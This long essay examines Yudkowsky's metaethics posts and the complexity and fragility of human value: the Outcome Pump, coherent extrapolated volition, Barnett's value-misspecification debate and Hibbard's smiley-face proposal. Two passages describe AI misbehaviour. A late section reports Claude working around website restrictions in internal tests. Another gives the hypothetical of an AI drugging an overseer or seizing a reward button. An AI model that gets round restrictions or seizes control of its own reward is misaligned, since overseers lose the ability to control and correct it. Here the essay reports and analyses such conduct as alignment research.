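# Yudkowsky's Metaethics and Fun Theory Sequences and the Complexity of Human Value

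## The posts and their account of what "right" means

Between November 2007 and January 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published a series of blog posts about what moral words mean, what humans value, and why those values are hard to give to a machine. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The posts appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about reasoning that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. He and Hanson also debated there how fast AI could improve itself, and the institute published the debate in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

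The institute's subject was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a very capable AI built so that its goals make the future good by human standards. He had described how to design one in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). The worry about very capable AI starts from viewing it as an optimizer, meaning any process that steers the world towards outcomes ranking high by some measure. Usually the measure is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number that an agent tries to make as high as possible. The measure need not be humane. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only terminal value, or thing wanted for its own sake, is the number of paperclips. Steel would be an instrumental value for it, wanted only because it leads to more paperclips.

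Yudkowsky once thought that nobody needed to put values into an AI. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he recalls believing in his youth that he had a duty to be ready to obey an external, objective morality as soon as he discovered it, and questioning even altruism and happiness in the meantime. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he lists "Eliezer1996" among the people who hoped that an AI free of flawed human instructions would arrive at virtue by itself. He argues against these earlier views in much of his 2008 writing.

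"The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", about an imaginary wish-granting device, came first, on 24 November 2007. The LessWrong Wiki's *Metaethics sequence* dates the posts on metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what makes moral claims true, from 20 June to 22 August 2008. LessWrong is the forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias and now hosts the posts. "Magical Categories", on teaching a machine with labelled examples, appeared on 24 August. Fun Theory, a sequence about what would make a future worth living in, ran from December 2008 into January 2009, and "Value is Fragile" followed on 29 January.

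The posts led to two theses. Complexity of value is the claim that humans have many terminal values and that these have no short description. Fragility of value is the claim that a future strongly optimized for almost all of these values, but missing one, could be worth almost nothing. Both theses bear on value specification, the task of producing a function that scores outcomes as humans would. Making an AI care about the score is a separate task. Judging whether a function scores outcomes correctly first requires an account of what "correctly" means.

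### "Should" runs backward

Yudkowsky gave his answer in *The Meaning of Right*, at the end of July 2008. He begins with how a mind comes to label an act right, and postpones the question of whether the labels are true. In his example, a train is heading toward a child strapped to the rails, and a switch will stop it. If someone should flip the switch, then someone should pull the string that flips it, and should press the button that pulls the string. Value passes backward from the child's survival to each act that helps cause it. He reports that he never thought to doubt this, even in the years when he was trying to doubt everything in ethics.

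Yudkowsky sketches a simple planning program that works the same way. The program searches forward from its possible actions and tags every state it can reach. It also searches backward from the states in which the child lives and tags every earlier state that leads to one of them. Where the two sets of tags meet, the program has a plan and executes it. The forward tag serves as "could" and the backward tag as "should". This account doesn't require the backward tag to be a physical ingredient of buttons.

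A reader objected in the comments that if the only way to press the button is to shoot a bystander, who will fall on it, the rightness of saving the child does not obviously flow back to the shot. Yudkowsky answered that wrongness flows back from the shooting too, and outweighs the rightness. The reader replied that moral philosophers do not usually treat right and wrong as amounts that can be added up. In the post, Yudkowsky briefly argues that even an ethics of duty has to look ahead, since it is hard to say whether moving your arm left or right is virtuous without knowing what happens next. This shows only that consequences matter in every morality, and he seems to want a stronger conclusion. The rest of the theory does not depend on that conclusion, because a computation that produces moral verdicts could contain rules about acts as well as scores for outcomes.

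### One fixed computation

Someone who presses the button so that the child lives can be asked why the child should live. They might answer that the child may become a scientist or a trade partner, but each answer raises the same question, and so does a general rule that all children should live. The chain of justifications stops at terminal values. Yudkowsky holds that natural selection left us with many of these, including survival, happiness, justice and people's control over their own lives. None of them always takes priority. He judges that it would be wrong to save the child if everyone on Earth lost the ability to love as a result, and any other value can be overridden in a similar way. He thinks the whole is just the sum of these values, and he rejects the common inference that some perfect criterion must lie behind them.

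"Right" then stands for a very large computation over all of these values. For the toy machine, "should" unpacks into "leads to the child living". For a human being, it unpacks into a sentence too long to write down, which she does not know even though she runs the computation every day. Yudkowsky also includes in the computation the moral arguments that would sway a person if she heard them, and much of the later dispute is about this addition. Our ancestors kept slaves and thought it right, and we believe they were mistaken. They could not have been mistaken if "right" meant whatever people value at the time. On his account, present values only approximate the ones a person would hold after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

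A judgment about such a thing can be true or false as long as there is a definite way to compute the property being judged. An example is a group of imaginary people whose brains automatically tag any group of objects with its remainder after division by five. Seventeen pebbles look "remainder-2-ish" to them, although they have never heard of division. Even if they mistook remainder-ness for an extra physical attribute, like electric charge, they would still be correct that seventeen pebbles are a 2 and not a 3.

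To specify whose computation "right" refers to, Yudkowsky borrows a distinction from programming. "Sexy" can be a 2-place word, a function that takes an admirer and a person and applies the admirer's tastes to that person. It can also be a 1-place word that takes only the person admired and applies one fixed set of tastes, which he labels Sexiness_20934. He treats "right" as a 1-place word. In notation that is not his, a relativist's word is Right(judge, act), while Yudkowsky's is Right_k(act), where k is one standard that stays the same whoever is judging.

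Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. On the 2-place reading, the pill makes killing right for you, because the function depends on your current desires. On the 1-place reading, the pill changes what you will do but not k, so killing remains wrong. You might kill anyway, but then "something other than morality" would be in control of you. The 1-place reading thus improves on simple subjectivism, the view that "right" means "what I now want", which wrongly implies that the pill makes killing right. It also explains why morality feels independent of anyone's opinion without placing it outside minds.

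A classic objection to definitions of this sort is G. E. Moore's 1903 argument that "good" cannot mean any natural property, because for any such property, such as pleasure, one can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Yudkowsky answers that "Why is happiness good?" unpacks into the question of why happiness matches {happiness + survival + justice + individuality + …}, which is like asking why 4 = 4, and that the question feels open because people cannot inspect their own computation. On his account, "that big function" and "right" refer to the same thing, but a person can use both without noticing this. This works as a reply to Moore, since a true identity can still be informative, as the discovery that water is H2O was. It does not show that "right" refers to the same function for the listener as for the speaker. Yudkowsky writes that the function is "the same thing that labels things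 right in your own brain", and several readers did not accept that claim.

### Minds that no argument reaches

Yudkowsky denies outright that any argument would persuade every possible mind. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* considers only minds that a trillion bits can specify, of which there are roughly two to the trillionth power. Each of these minds is a chance for a claim about all of them to be false, and for a claim that at least one has some feature to be true. So for any argument, one should expect some possible mind that does not accept it.

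The sheer number of possible minds doesn't prove that some mind would reject any given argument, so Yudkowsky also describes how to construct one. Suppose a certain transistor in a mind goes to +3 volts when the mind accepts the argument. A near copy could have a trapdoor under that transistor, from which a little grey man climbs at the crucial moment and sets it to −3 volts. No law of physics forbids the copy. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost inside the machine that reads the program and rejects it if it is unreasonable, but there is no such ghost apart from the program itself.

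*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (10 August 2008) turns the point into a parable. The Pebblesorters care only about making correct heaps of pebbles, but they cannot say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps held 23 or 29. A great leader once proclaimed 91 correct, but later generations saw the error and scattered his heaps. A nuclear war between two countries over heaps of 1957 ended when a philosopher exhibited a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, which rules out 91 (7 × 13) and 1957 (19 × 103), though no Pebblesorter has found this pattern. The Pebblesorters therefore have a standard they can be wrong about and can learn to apply better, so their Heap Relativists are mistaken to think that opinion about heaps has only ever drifted at random.

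Most Pebblesorters make a different mistake. Because smarter creatures have always built better heaps, most Pebblesorters are sure that a superintelligent AI would easily see that a heap of 8 is incorrect, so they build one carelessly. They think that even an AI whose utility function called for heaps of 91 would notice the error and rewrite itself. Yudkowsky means the reader to see that it would keep building heaps of 91.

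One commenter replied that the Pebblesorters need only program a superintelligence to make "correct" heaps, because it would easily work out that they wanted prime-numbered heaps. He is right that it would work this out, but it would act on the discovery only if its goal referred to the Pebblesorters' standard, which they cannot yet write down.

Moral realism can survive this argument, because it needs only moral truths that suitably equipped reasoners can discover. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to probability. After someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, a standard rule gives 5/7 for red on the next draw, but a mind with different starting assumptions can arrive at 2/7 without breaking any law of probability. Some possible mind will also reject physics, yet nobody seems confused about physics on that account, as a commenter remarked under ChrisHallquist's *Why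 didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* (2013). The argument does rule out what Eliezer1996 hoped, that any sufficiently clever machine will turn out good however people build it.

### Arguments not yet heard

The clause about arguments a person has yet to hear goes back to an earlier proposal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. His volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. In another example, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Extrapolating that wish leads to a later Fred who is horrified by the plan.

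The proposal is that a Friendly AI should first work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might counter a weak and confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be more reluctant to steer humanity into a specific future than to keep it out of one, and to shut down safely if the extrapolation proved too chaotic.

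This looks like the idea in the 2008 posts, treated as an engineering problem. In *The Meaning of Right*, two people who argue about morality are comparing their approximations of what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Nobody can write down what that would be, so the AI gets instructions for finding it.

There may be no single function to find. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, made this point in *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012). In mathematics, a checked proof in a consistent system rules out a proof of the opposite. Moral arguments have no such test, and people often overturn them with other moral arguments. If the argument a person hears first affects which ones persuade her, then "the values she would hold after hearing them all" describes several sets of values. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar problem in 2004. He used "spread" for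 cases where an extrapolation becomes unpredictable and "muddle" for cases where a person's wishes contradict each other, but these terms don't show how common such cases are.

### Whose function?

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2012 with *By Which It May Be Judged*, in which three people find a pie. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks fairness means taking everyone's idea of fairness equally into account. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy and denies that he is just imposing his own definition. He argues that Xannon's version is circular, like defining numbers as whatever anyone thinks is a number. People need something like axioms to settle what they are talking about, and applying those axioms to this pie gives "a third each".

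He then adapts an old argument about God. If no change in God's commands could make it good to slaughter babies, goodness does not come from God. No change in any physical object could make it good either, so he concludes that rightness must be a logical matter, like the product of two numbers. He insists that this is not moral anti-realism. On his account, it really is better to save lives than to make paperclips, because "better" names a function that ranks life above paperclips. The paperclip maximizer has not made an error about that ranking, because it computes a different function.

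On the blog Rationally Speaking (2013) the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci agreed with much of this, but objected that morality cannot be logic all the way down, because it rests on contingent facts about human beings. Yudkowsky's defenders pointed to the Pebblesorters. Some accident of history explains why they care about primes, and it has no bearing on whether 91 is prime. I think the defenders win that exchange, but

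 the contingency has only moved. It now lies in which function a creature's words pick out.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why people may disagree about what is fair. Someone may have reasoned badly from shared axioms or have the facts wrong. Or the parties may attach different functions to the word, in which case they have no common question to disagree about and simply want different things. Philosophers who read the posts found this hard to accept. Suppose Bob opposes abortion, Jane defends it, and no fact or argument would ever move either of them. They seem to disagree about one question, but on this account they are answering different ones. Yudkowsky can say that neither can inspect the computation, so neither can know that no argument would move them, and it makes sense to keep arguing. That explains why Bob and Jane seem to disagree, but the critics wanted an account on which they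 actually do.

How often humans are in Bob and Jane's position is an empirical question. Yudkowsky expects a great deal of overlap among "neurologically intact" people because they share a psychology, with psychopaths as an exception. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, was not persuaded. He wrote in ChrisHallquist's thread that he could find an argument that something like moral realism is possible in a world of physics, but no argument for the strong convergence of values that would make it true.

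LessWrong's entry on metaethics places Yudkowsky's theory closest to the moral functionalism of the philosopher Frank Jackson, on which moral words refer to whatever ordinary properties fit the role those words play in our moral thinking. The entry calls Yudkowsky a cognitivist, someone who holds that moral sentences are true or false, but not a realist. As noted, though, he rejects the label "anti-realist". Much of this disagreement is about what "realism" means. He is a realist if the word requires only that some moral statements are true, but not if it requires a standard that does not depend on what the speaker's kind happens to value.

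A more exact description is that "right" works as a rigid designator, an expression that picks out the same thing in every imagined situation, as "George Washington" does and "the first person to climb Everest" does not. The speaker's actual values determine which function "right" picks out, and it still picks out that function in imagined situations where the speaker's values change. Yudkowsky resisted the comparison in 2012, saying that he cares about fairness itself and not about the word. When a reader explained that philosophers mean nothing more mysterious than this by the term, he replied that he would like to agree and delete the paragraph about it, but that other readers would then bring the comparison up again. Rigid subjectivism therefore seems the fairest label for his view, and the hope that humans will converge is separate from it.

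Many readers did not get that far, and LessWrong's entry records Yudkowsky's own worry that the sequence had failed to convey its central point. A commenter called Ishaan, in ChrisHallquist's thread, attributed the confusion to two senses of "good". Most people are willing to say that a paperclip maximizer thinks paperclips are good, but in Yudkowsky's usage it doesn't think that and just does not care about good. Anyone who misses this will see a contradiction between his claim that there are definite moral truths and his claim that no argument persuades every mind. Another commenter, komponisto, complained that Yudkowsky argues for identifying human morality with humanity's extrapolated volition, but never for the general principle that any creature's morality is its extrapolated volition. A third could not tell whether each person had their own function or everybody shared one. Yudkowsky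 caused that confusion by switching between "my" function, "yours" and "ours" without saying when he does so.

The difference matters in practice to someone who means to build an AI. One reader of *The Meaning of Right* concluded that Yudkowsky was now morally obliged to build a machine that enforced his personal morality, and that everyone else was obliged to stop him. Yudkowsky told him to look for a notion of obligation that does not oblige people to take over the world, and hinted that it would have to be more complicated than maximizing paperclips. Someone who values other people's control over their own lives has a reason to build an AI for all of them, and coherent extrapolated volition does include all of humankind. But on this theory, that reason can come only from the programmer's own values.

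## The argument that human values cannot be stated briefly

Yudkowsky holds that "right" stands for one fixed computation, and he argues that this computation cannot be stated briefly. If everything people want came down to happiness, or to having descendants, a programmer could give an AI that one rule. His argument that it doesn't starts with how people came to want things at all.

### Many drives from one criterion

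Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why humans invented condoms. Natural selection favours genes only according to how many copies reach later generations, including copies in relatives. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness. An engineer trying to maximize it would have built creatures that wanted nothing else. They would eat because they knew that reproduction requires food, give up sweets as soon as sweets did harm, and have no interest in contraception. But no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and most people who learn about it feel no urge to maximize it.

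Yudkowsky's explanation is that rewards evolved before planning. An animal cannot foresee that fat eaten in autumn will carry it through the winter to mate in spring, so selection favoured brains that found fatty food immediately rewarding. Building nests, scaring off rivals, helping siblings and having sex became rewarding in the same way. When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used that ability to get more of the rewards they already had. Replacing these rewards with the single goal of fitness would have meant redesigning the whole system at once, which natural selection can't do. It left humans with "a thousand shards of desire", which they pursue whether or not children result.

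This explains why people have many drives and why reproduction is not the hidden purpose of them all, but it does not show how many of the drives are terminal values. People learn to want money, and much of what adults defend as an end in itself may have begun as a means to something more basic. If a few drives plus learning produce the rest, the list of terminal values could be fairly short. A good reply on Yudkowsky's side is that a want that began as a means can become an end. Sex served reproduction throughout evolutionary history, and people now want it for itself.

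### A machine that grants wishes

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump to show what can happen when a powerful process works towards a briefly stated goal. The Pump has no mind. It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Someone who specifies heads and then flips a coin will see heads, because time resets whenever the coin lands tails. If the outcome is too improbable, the device breaks down before the outcome occurs.

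The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. An outcome's final probability is then proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of avoiding a reset. If the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds for a fair coin become 0.5 × 0.99 to 0.5 × 0.01, or 99 to 1, in favour of tails. The user can therefore ask for as much of something as possible without knowing the maximum. For example, with a machine that spits out money, a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100 multiplies the odds of $100 over $10 by ten.

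Suppose your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair, so you cannot go in after her. The Pump doesn't accept English, but it can recognise her from a photograph and measure distances. You set the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

The Pump has done exactly what you set it to do. Yudkowsky gives no figures for the fire, so these are purely illustrative:

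| Outcome | Ordinary probability | Chance of escaping a reset | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone carries her out | 0.1 | 1 in 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The gas main explodes | 0.0001 | 1 in 10⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

The explosion starts out a thousand times less likely than the rescue. But it throws her further, so the device keeps that outcome ten thousand times as often, which makes it ten times likelier than the rescue. If the device kept it only a hundred times as often, the rescue would still be ten times likelier. So the danger of a crude wish depends on how strongly the device favors outcomes that fit the wish, and Yudkowsky exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from his warning.

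The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every wish automatically assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to histories in which the user presses it. The button is meant to exclude any outcome the user would hate, but it excludes only those in which the user manages to press it. For example, a burning beam could fall from the sky and crush the user as they reach for the button.

### Why patches do not help

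The obvious repair is to add a clause forbidding explosions. With that clause in place, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky drafts the sort of wish that further repairs would produce. It rules out outcomes in which the walls crumble and the building no longer has boundaries, and outcomes in which a rescue worker removes her body after the fire is out.

People don't see the need for such clauses beforehand, because plans they would find appalling never occur to them. Yudkowsky's evidence is an example from biology. Some early biologists expected that selection among groups for small populations would produce animals that restrained their own breeding. When experimenters imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, the animals became cannibals instead, eating immature females in particular. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would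 have used themselves.

Each clause also records a judgment that you reached in some other way. You reject blowing up a building with your mother inside because you foresee that she would die and you want her to live, not because your brain stores a rule against it. Writing clauses means recording such judgments one at a time for every way events could go, like building a calculator by listing sums.

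Stating the values that produce the verdicts also takes more than "keep her alive." You also want her not to be burned or traumatized, and to stay in contact with her family and friends. You would accept the death of the family dog in exchange for her life, though you would rather avoid it. You might hesitate over the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and your answer might change if she had a terminal illness. Nobody can say in advance which of these values will be relevant to the route the Pump takes. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie with that entire morality would not need a wish, because it could act on the values that led you to make one.

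The examples show that the short wishes Yudkowsky tries go wrong once the device is powerful enough, but they do not quite establish his conclusion. A short wish that limited how far the device could depart from ordinary events, for instance, might avoid disaster even though it left out most of what people care about. Yudkowsky does not consider that possibility in the post, so his conclusion holds best for wishes that direct a powerful device to achieve as much as it can.

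### How long is a morality?

Yudkowsky puts the claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. The first million digits of pi have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Brains are finite, so some finite program would reproduce all the judgments a person would make, but Yudkowsky argues that this program need not be short.

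Nobody has measured the length of the shortest program that specifies human values, and no general method exists for doing so. A working program would prove that the complexity is no greater than the program's own length, but failing to find a shorter one doesn't prove that none exists. The failed wishes are good evidence that human values are complex, but they can't rule out a short statement that nobody has thought of.

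A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's account of evolution seems to limit how complex human values can be. If our values come from natural selection, the information behind them has to fit in the human genome, which has about three billion base pairs. At two bits each, that is roughly 750 megabytes for the entire body. The commenter estimated that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, is about a thousand times bigger, so no one who accepts the evolutionary account should be surprised that human values fit inside it.

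The limit is sound for the drives people inherit, but it is far too high to suggest that a single rule could capture human values. One per cent of the genome would still fill a few thousand printed pages. The limit also does not cover everything an adult values. Genes build a brain that then learns from parents, a language and a culture, and a program that reproduced an adult's judgments would need whatever part of that experience had shaped them. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program that grew a simulated person from a genome might be fairly short and yet take far too long to answer any question.

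The length of a description also depends on what its reader already has. "Whatever that woman would want" is a brief instruction for a machine that can study the woman. A page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI, suggested that a rule for working out human values from evidence might be much shorter than the values themselves. It added that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a rule.

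### GPT-4 as a judge of outcomes

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes that page and argues that language models had since made the problem look much easier. His claim is about specifying human values, which he distinguishes from understanding them. Specifying them takes a scoring function that people can consult. An AI that understands them can work out what people would judge good, but it might lie about this or say nothing. Barnett accepts that Yudkowsky's institute had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

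Barnett wrote that GPT-4 gives sensible answers to ethical questions, usually does what its user means, and can tell good outcomes from bad ones, at least in text, nearly as reliably as an average person. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function". He chose the average person as his standard because Yudkowsky's post is about the judgments "you would make", which an ordinary brain contains. He thought it unfair to demand an ideal judge afterwards.

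Barnett also collected evidence that the institute had expected specification to be hard. Nate Soares, one of its leading researchers, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

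Barnett guesses that they expected machines to master language only shortly before becoming dangerous, too late for anyone to use the skill. Some evidence supports this. In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". His colleague Rob Bensinger later acknowledged that neither of them had predicted that AI would reach GPT-4's command of language so early.

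Barnett has the better case on the history. But GPT-4 does not show that human values are simple. Its judgments come from a very large network trained on an enormous amount of text, and nobody has reduced them to a short rule. GPT-4 does weaken the inference that, because our values have no short description, we cannot get a usable description into a machine. Barnett similarly concludes that an AI must learn human values because they are too complex for anyone to write in by hand, and that this complexity is little evidence about how hard it is to build an AI that pursues them.

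### Knowing and caring

The institute usually replied that getting an AI to care had always been the harder part. Its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, illustrates this with contraception. People learned what natural selection "intended" sex for, but did not decide that contraceptives were abhorrent. An AI could likewise know exactly what its makers intended and have no motive to do it.

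Bensinger had made a similar argument in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett reads the essay differently from those who cite it against him. On his reading, the genie cares about the utility function its programmers wrote but not about what they meant to write, so a faulty specification is still part of the problem.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were presenting the post as proof that he had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand or predict human values. He wrote that the post's example, the Outcome Pump, is not an AI, and that the post is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for how much one must get a superintelligence to want. He is right that the Pump's failures are not failures of understanding, since it understands nothing. One reviewer of Barnett's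 essay nevertheless found it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI.

Barnett answered in the comments that he had never attributed that view to the institute. He argued that if developers have a function that reliably scores states of the world, the AI only has to care about that function, which is easy to point to however complicated its contents are. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as something physical. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, gets the same result. The Regret Button has the same flaw. Barnett was more hopeful about supervision, because checking work tends to be easier than doing it and developers can use other AI tools to help.

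Another participant pointed out that complexity matters less to this dispute than it seems. If human values take N bits to specify and developers have no influence over which N-bit goal an AI ends up with, the chance of getting the right one is 1 in 2ᴺ. For a goal of only 100 bits, that is less than 1 in 10³⁰, so the AI would almost certainly end up with the wrong goal even if the right one were very simple. If developers had complete control, they could install a complex goal as easily as a simple one. Complexity matters much only when developers can steer an AI's goals roughly and training determines the rest.

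### Following intent in 2026

Developers now rely openly on what their models have learned about human purposes, a very different approach from adding clauses about explosions and windows. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announces a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The announcement says models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds advice on using context to work out what people intend.

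A written document can do this job only because the model already has the concepts that the document's words refer to. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company says it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because of the human text in its training. The Outcome Pump had no concept of a rescue, so its user had to specify distance from the centre of a building instead.

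But OpenAI does not want the genie that Yudkowsky called safe, which would do what you should wish for without waiting for you to wish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the Spec that rejects both this and literal obedience. It says that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's control over their own life. The model may suggest that a user could come to regret an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The Spec's most relevant principle to the burning building is the one about controlling side effects. It used to have the Spec's highest level of authority, and Mowshowitz regrets that users can now override it.

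OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions the company had not intended, including some on real websites and some that worked around restrictions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access during internal evaluations.

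Barnett predicted in 2023 that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron, and none of these cases is nearly as dramatic as flooding a room. They do resemble the Pump in that Claude took routes people would have ruled out. One cannot tell from the actions alone whether Claude misjudged what people wanted or gave it too little weight. If the same model would have called the step unacceptable when asked beforehand, better knowledge of human values would not have prevented it.

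## The argument that labelled examples do not settle what we mean

If nobody can write human values down briefly, a programmer could try to teach them by example. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed this in a 2001 article, "Super-Intelligent Machines". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into far more intelligent machines as their "innate emotional values". Human happiness would reinforce whatever the more intelligent machines had just done, and unhappiness would discourage it.

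Yudkowsky attacked the plan in a draft book chapter in 2006 and again in *Magical Categories* in 2008. He asked whether the trained recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence that used the recogniser as its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, which are much easier to make than happy people.

Hibbard answered in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), an email to several mailing lists, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that it would "certainly not be fooled" by smiley faces. In his *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

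### Seeing a difference and sorting by it

Yudkowsky (2006), in an email also headed *Re: Two draft papers*, agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. Even a trivial program can tell a photo of a hidden tank from a photo of empty forest, because the two files contain different 1s and 0s. But to classify pictures, the machine has to put each new one into a "yes" or "no" pile, and Hibbard needs it to choose the pile he would have chosen. That choice isn't in the picture. For example, someone sorting paintings by expression would put the Mona Lisa with the smiles, but someone looking for happy people would not, because she is only paint.

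Suppose a machine is trained on three human smiles, labelled yes, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled no. Later, when it is superintelligent, it comes across a fourth human smile, a galaxy and a molecular smiley face. It could classify the smiley face as a smile or not, and either choice would be consistent with every label it received. It may understand exactly how the smiley face differs from a human smile and still count both as smiles.

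There is no contradiction, because a superintelligence would surely work out which classification Hibbard intended but, like the Pebblesorters' AI, would not have to act on it.

Hibbard had already changed the design in a 2004 paper, which let the machine go on learning what happiness looks like and rewarded it for getting this right with agreement from the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because the machine now had to classify agreement and might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard also suggested further conditions, such as treating a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that the machine would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. These conditions resemble the clauses people want to add to a wish for the Outcome Pump. Continued learning seems a better idea than Yudkowsky allowed, though, because people could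 correct a misclassification when it first appeared, if they noticed it and could still stop the machine.

### How many concepts fit the examples

Yudkowsky supports his point by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is any rule that assigns yes or no to every image, there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

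A much smaller case shows how labels reduce the number of possible concepts. There are 2^4 = 16 possible images of 2 by 2 binary pixels, and 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts, each of which assigns yes or no to every image. Each new labelled image rules out exactly half of the concepts that fit the previous labels.

| Distinct images labelled | Concepts that still fit | Of these, how many answer "yes" for a given unseen image |
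|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 32,768 |
| 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 |

After twelve labels, four images remain unseen and 2^4 = 16 concepts still fit. For any of those four images, eight of the concepts include it and eight exclude it. The split is still even when only one image is left. A learner that relied on the labels alone would therefore have to see the label of every possible image to identify the concept.

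Real learners manage with far fewer because they prefer some of the fitting concepts to others. Computer scientists call this built-in preference inductive bias. Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote, covers any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the examples. In the small case, suppose that all twelve labels agree with the rule "yes if the top-left pixel is black". A learner that prefers rules about a single pixel will choose this one, since no other single-pixel rule can fit, and can then label all four unseen images. Riddle (1999) says that a learner without any prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying something it hasn't seen.

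The count is correct, but it applies to anything a machine might learn. A huge number of concepts fit any set of cat photos, yet neural networks recognise new cats very well. So the count shows that the learner's bias largely determines which concept it learns, but Yudkowsky needs some further reason to expect that bias to be wrong for human values.

### The tank story

He points out that past success guarantees nothing once a machine meets situations that differ from its training. He illustrates this with a story that he had seen in several versions but never managed to trace. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of forest without tanks. The network then correctly classifies all of another 100 photos that they had held back, but it does no better than chance when the Pentagon tests it on its own photos. The researchers had photographed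 the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same photos. He also imagined researchers who wanted a weather detector and found that they had built a tank detector instead.

The story is probably false. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the essayist Gwern, collects published versions going back to 1992, and they differ on whose tanks they were, where the photos came from and what the network really detected. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he was the source. He said he had attended a talk on a tank-detecting network about fifty years earlier and suggested that it was only separating bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone checked. Gwern thinks the talk was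 probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose team was already interested in processing images to remove brightness differences.

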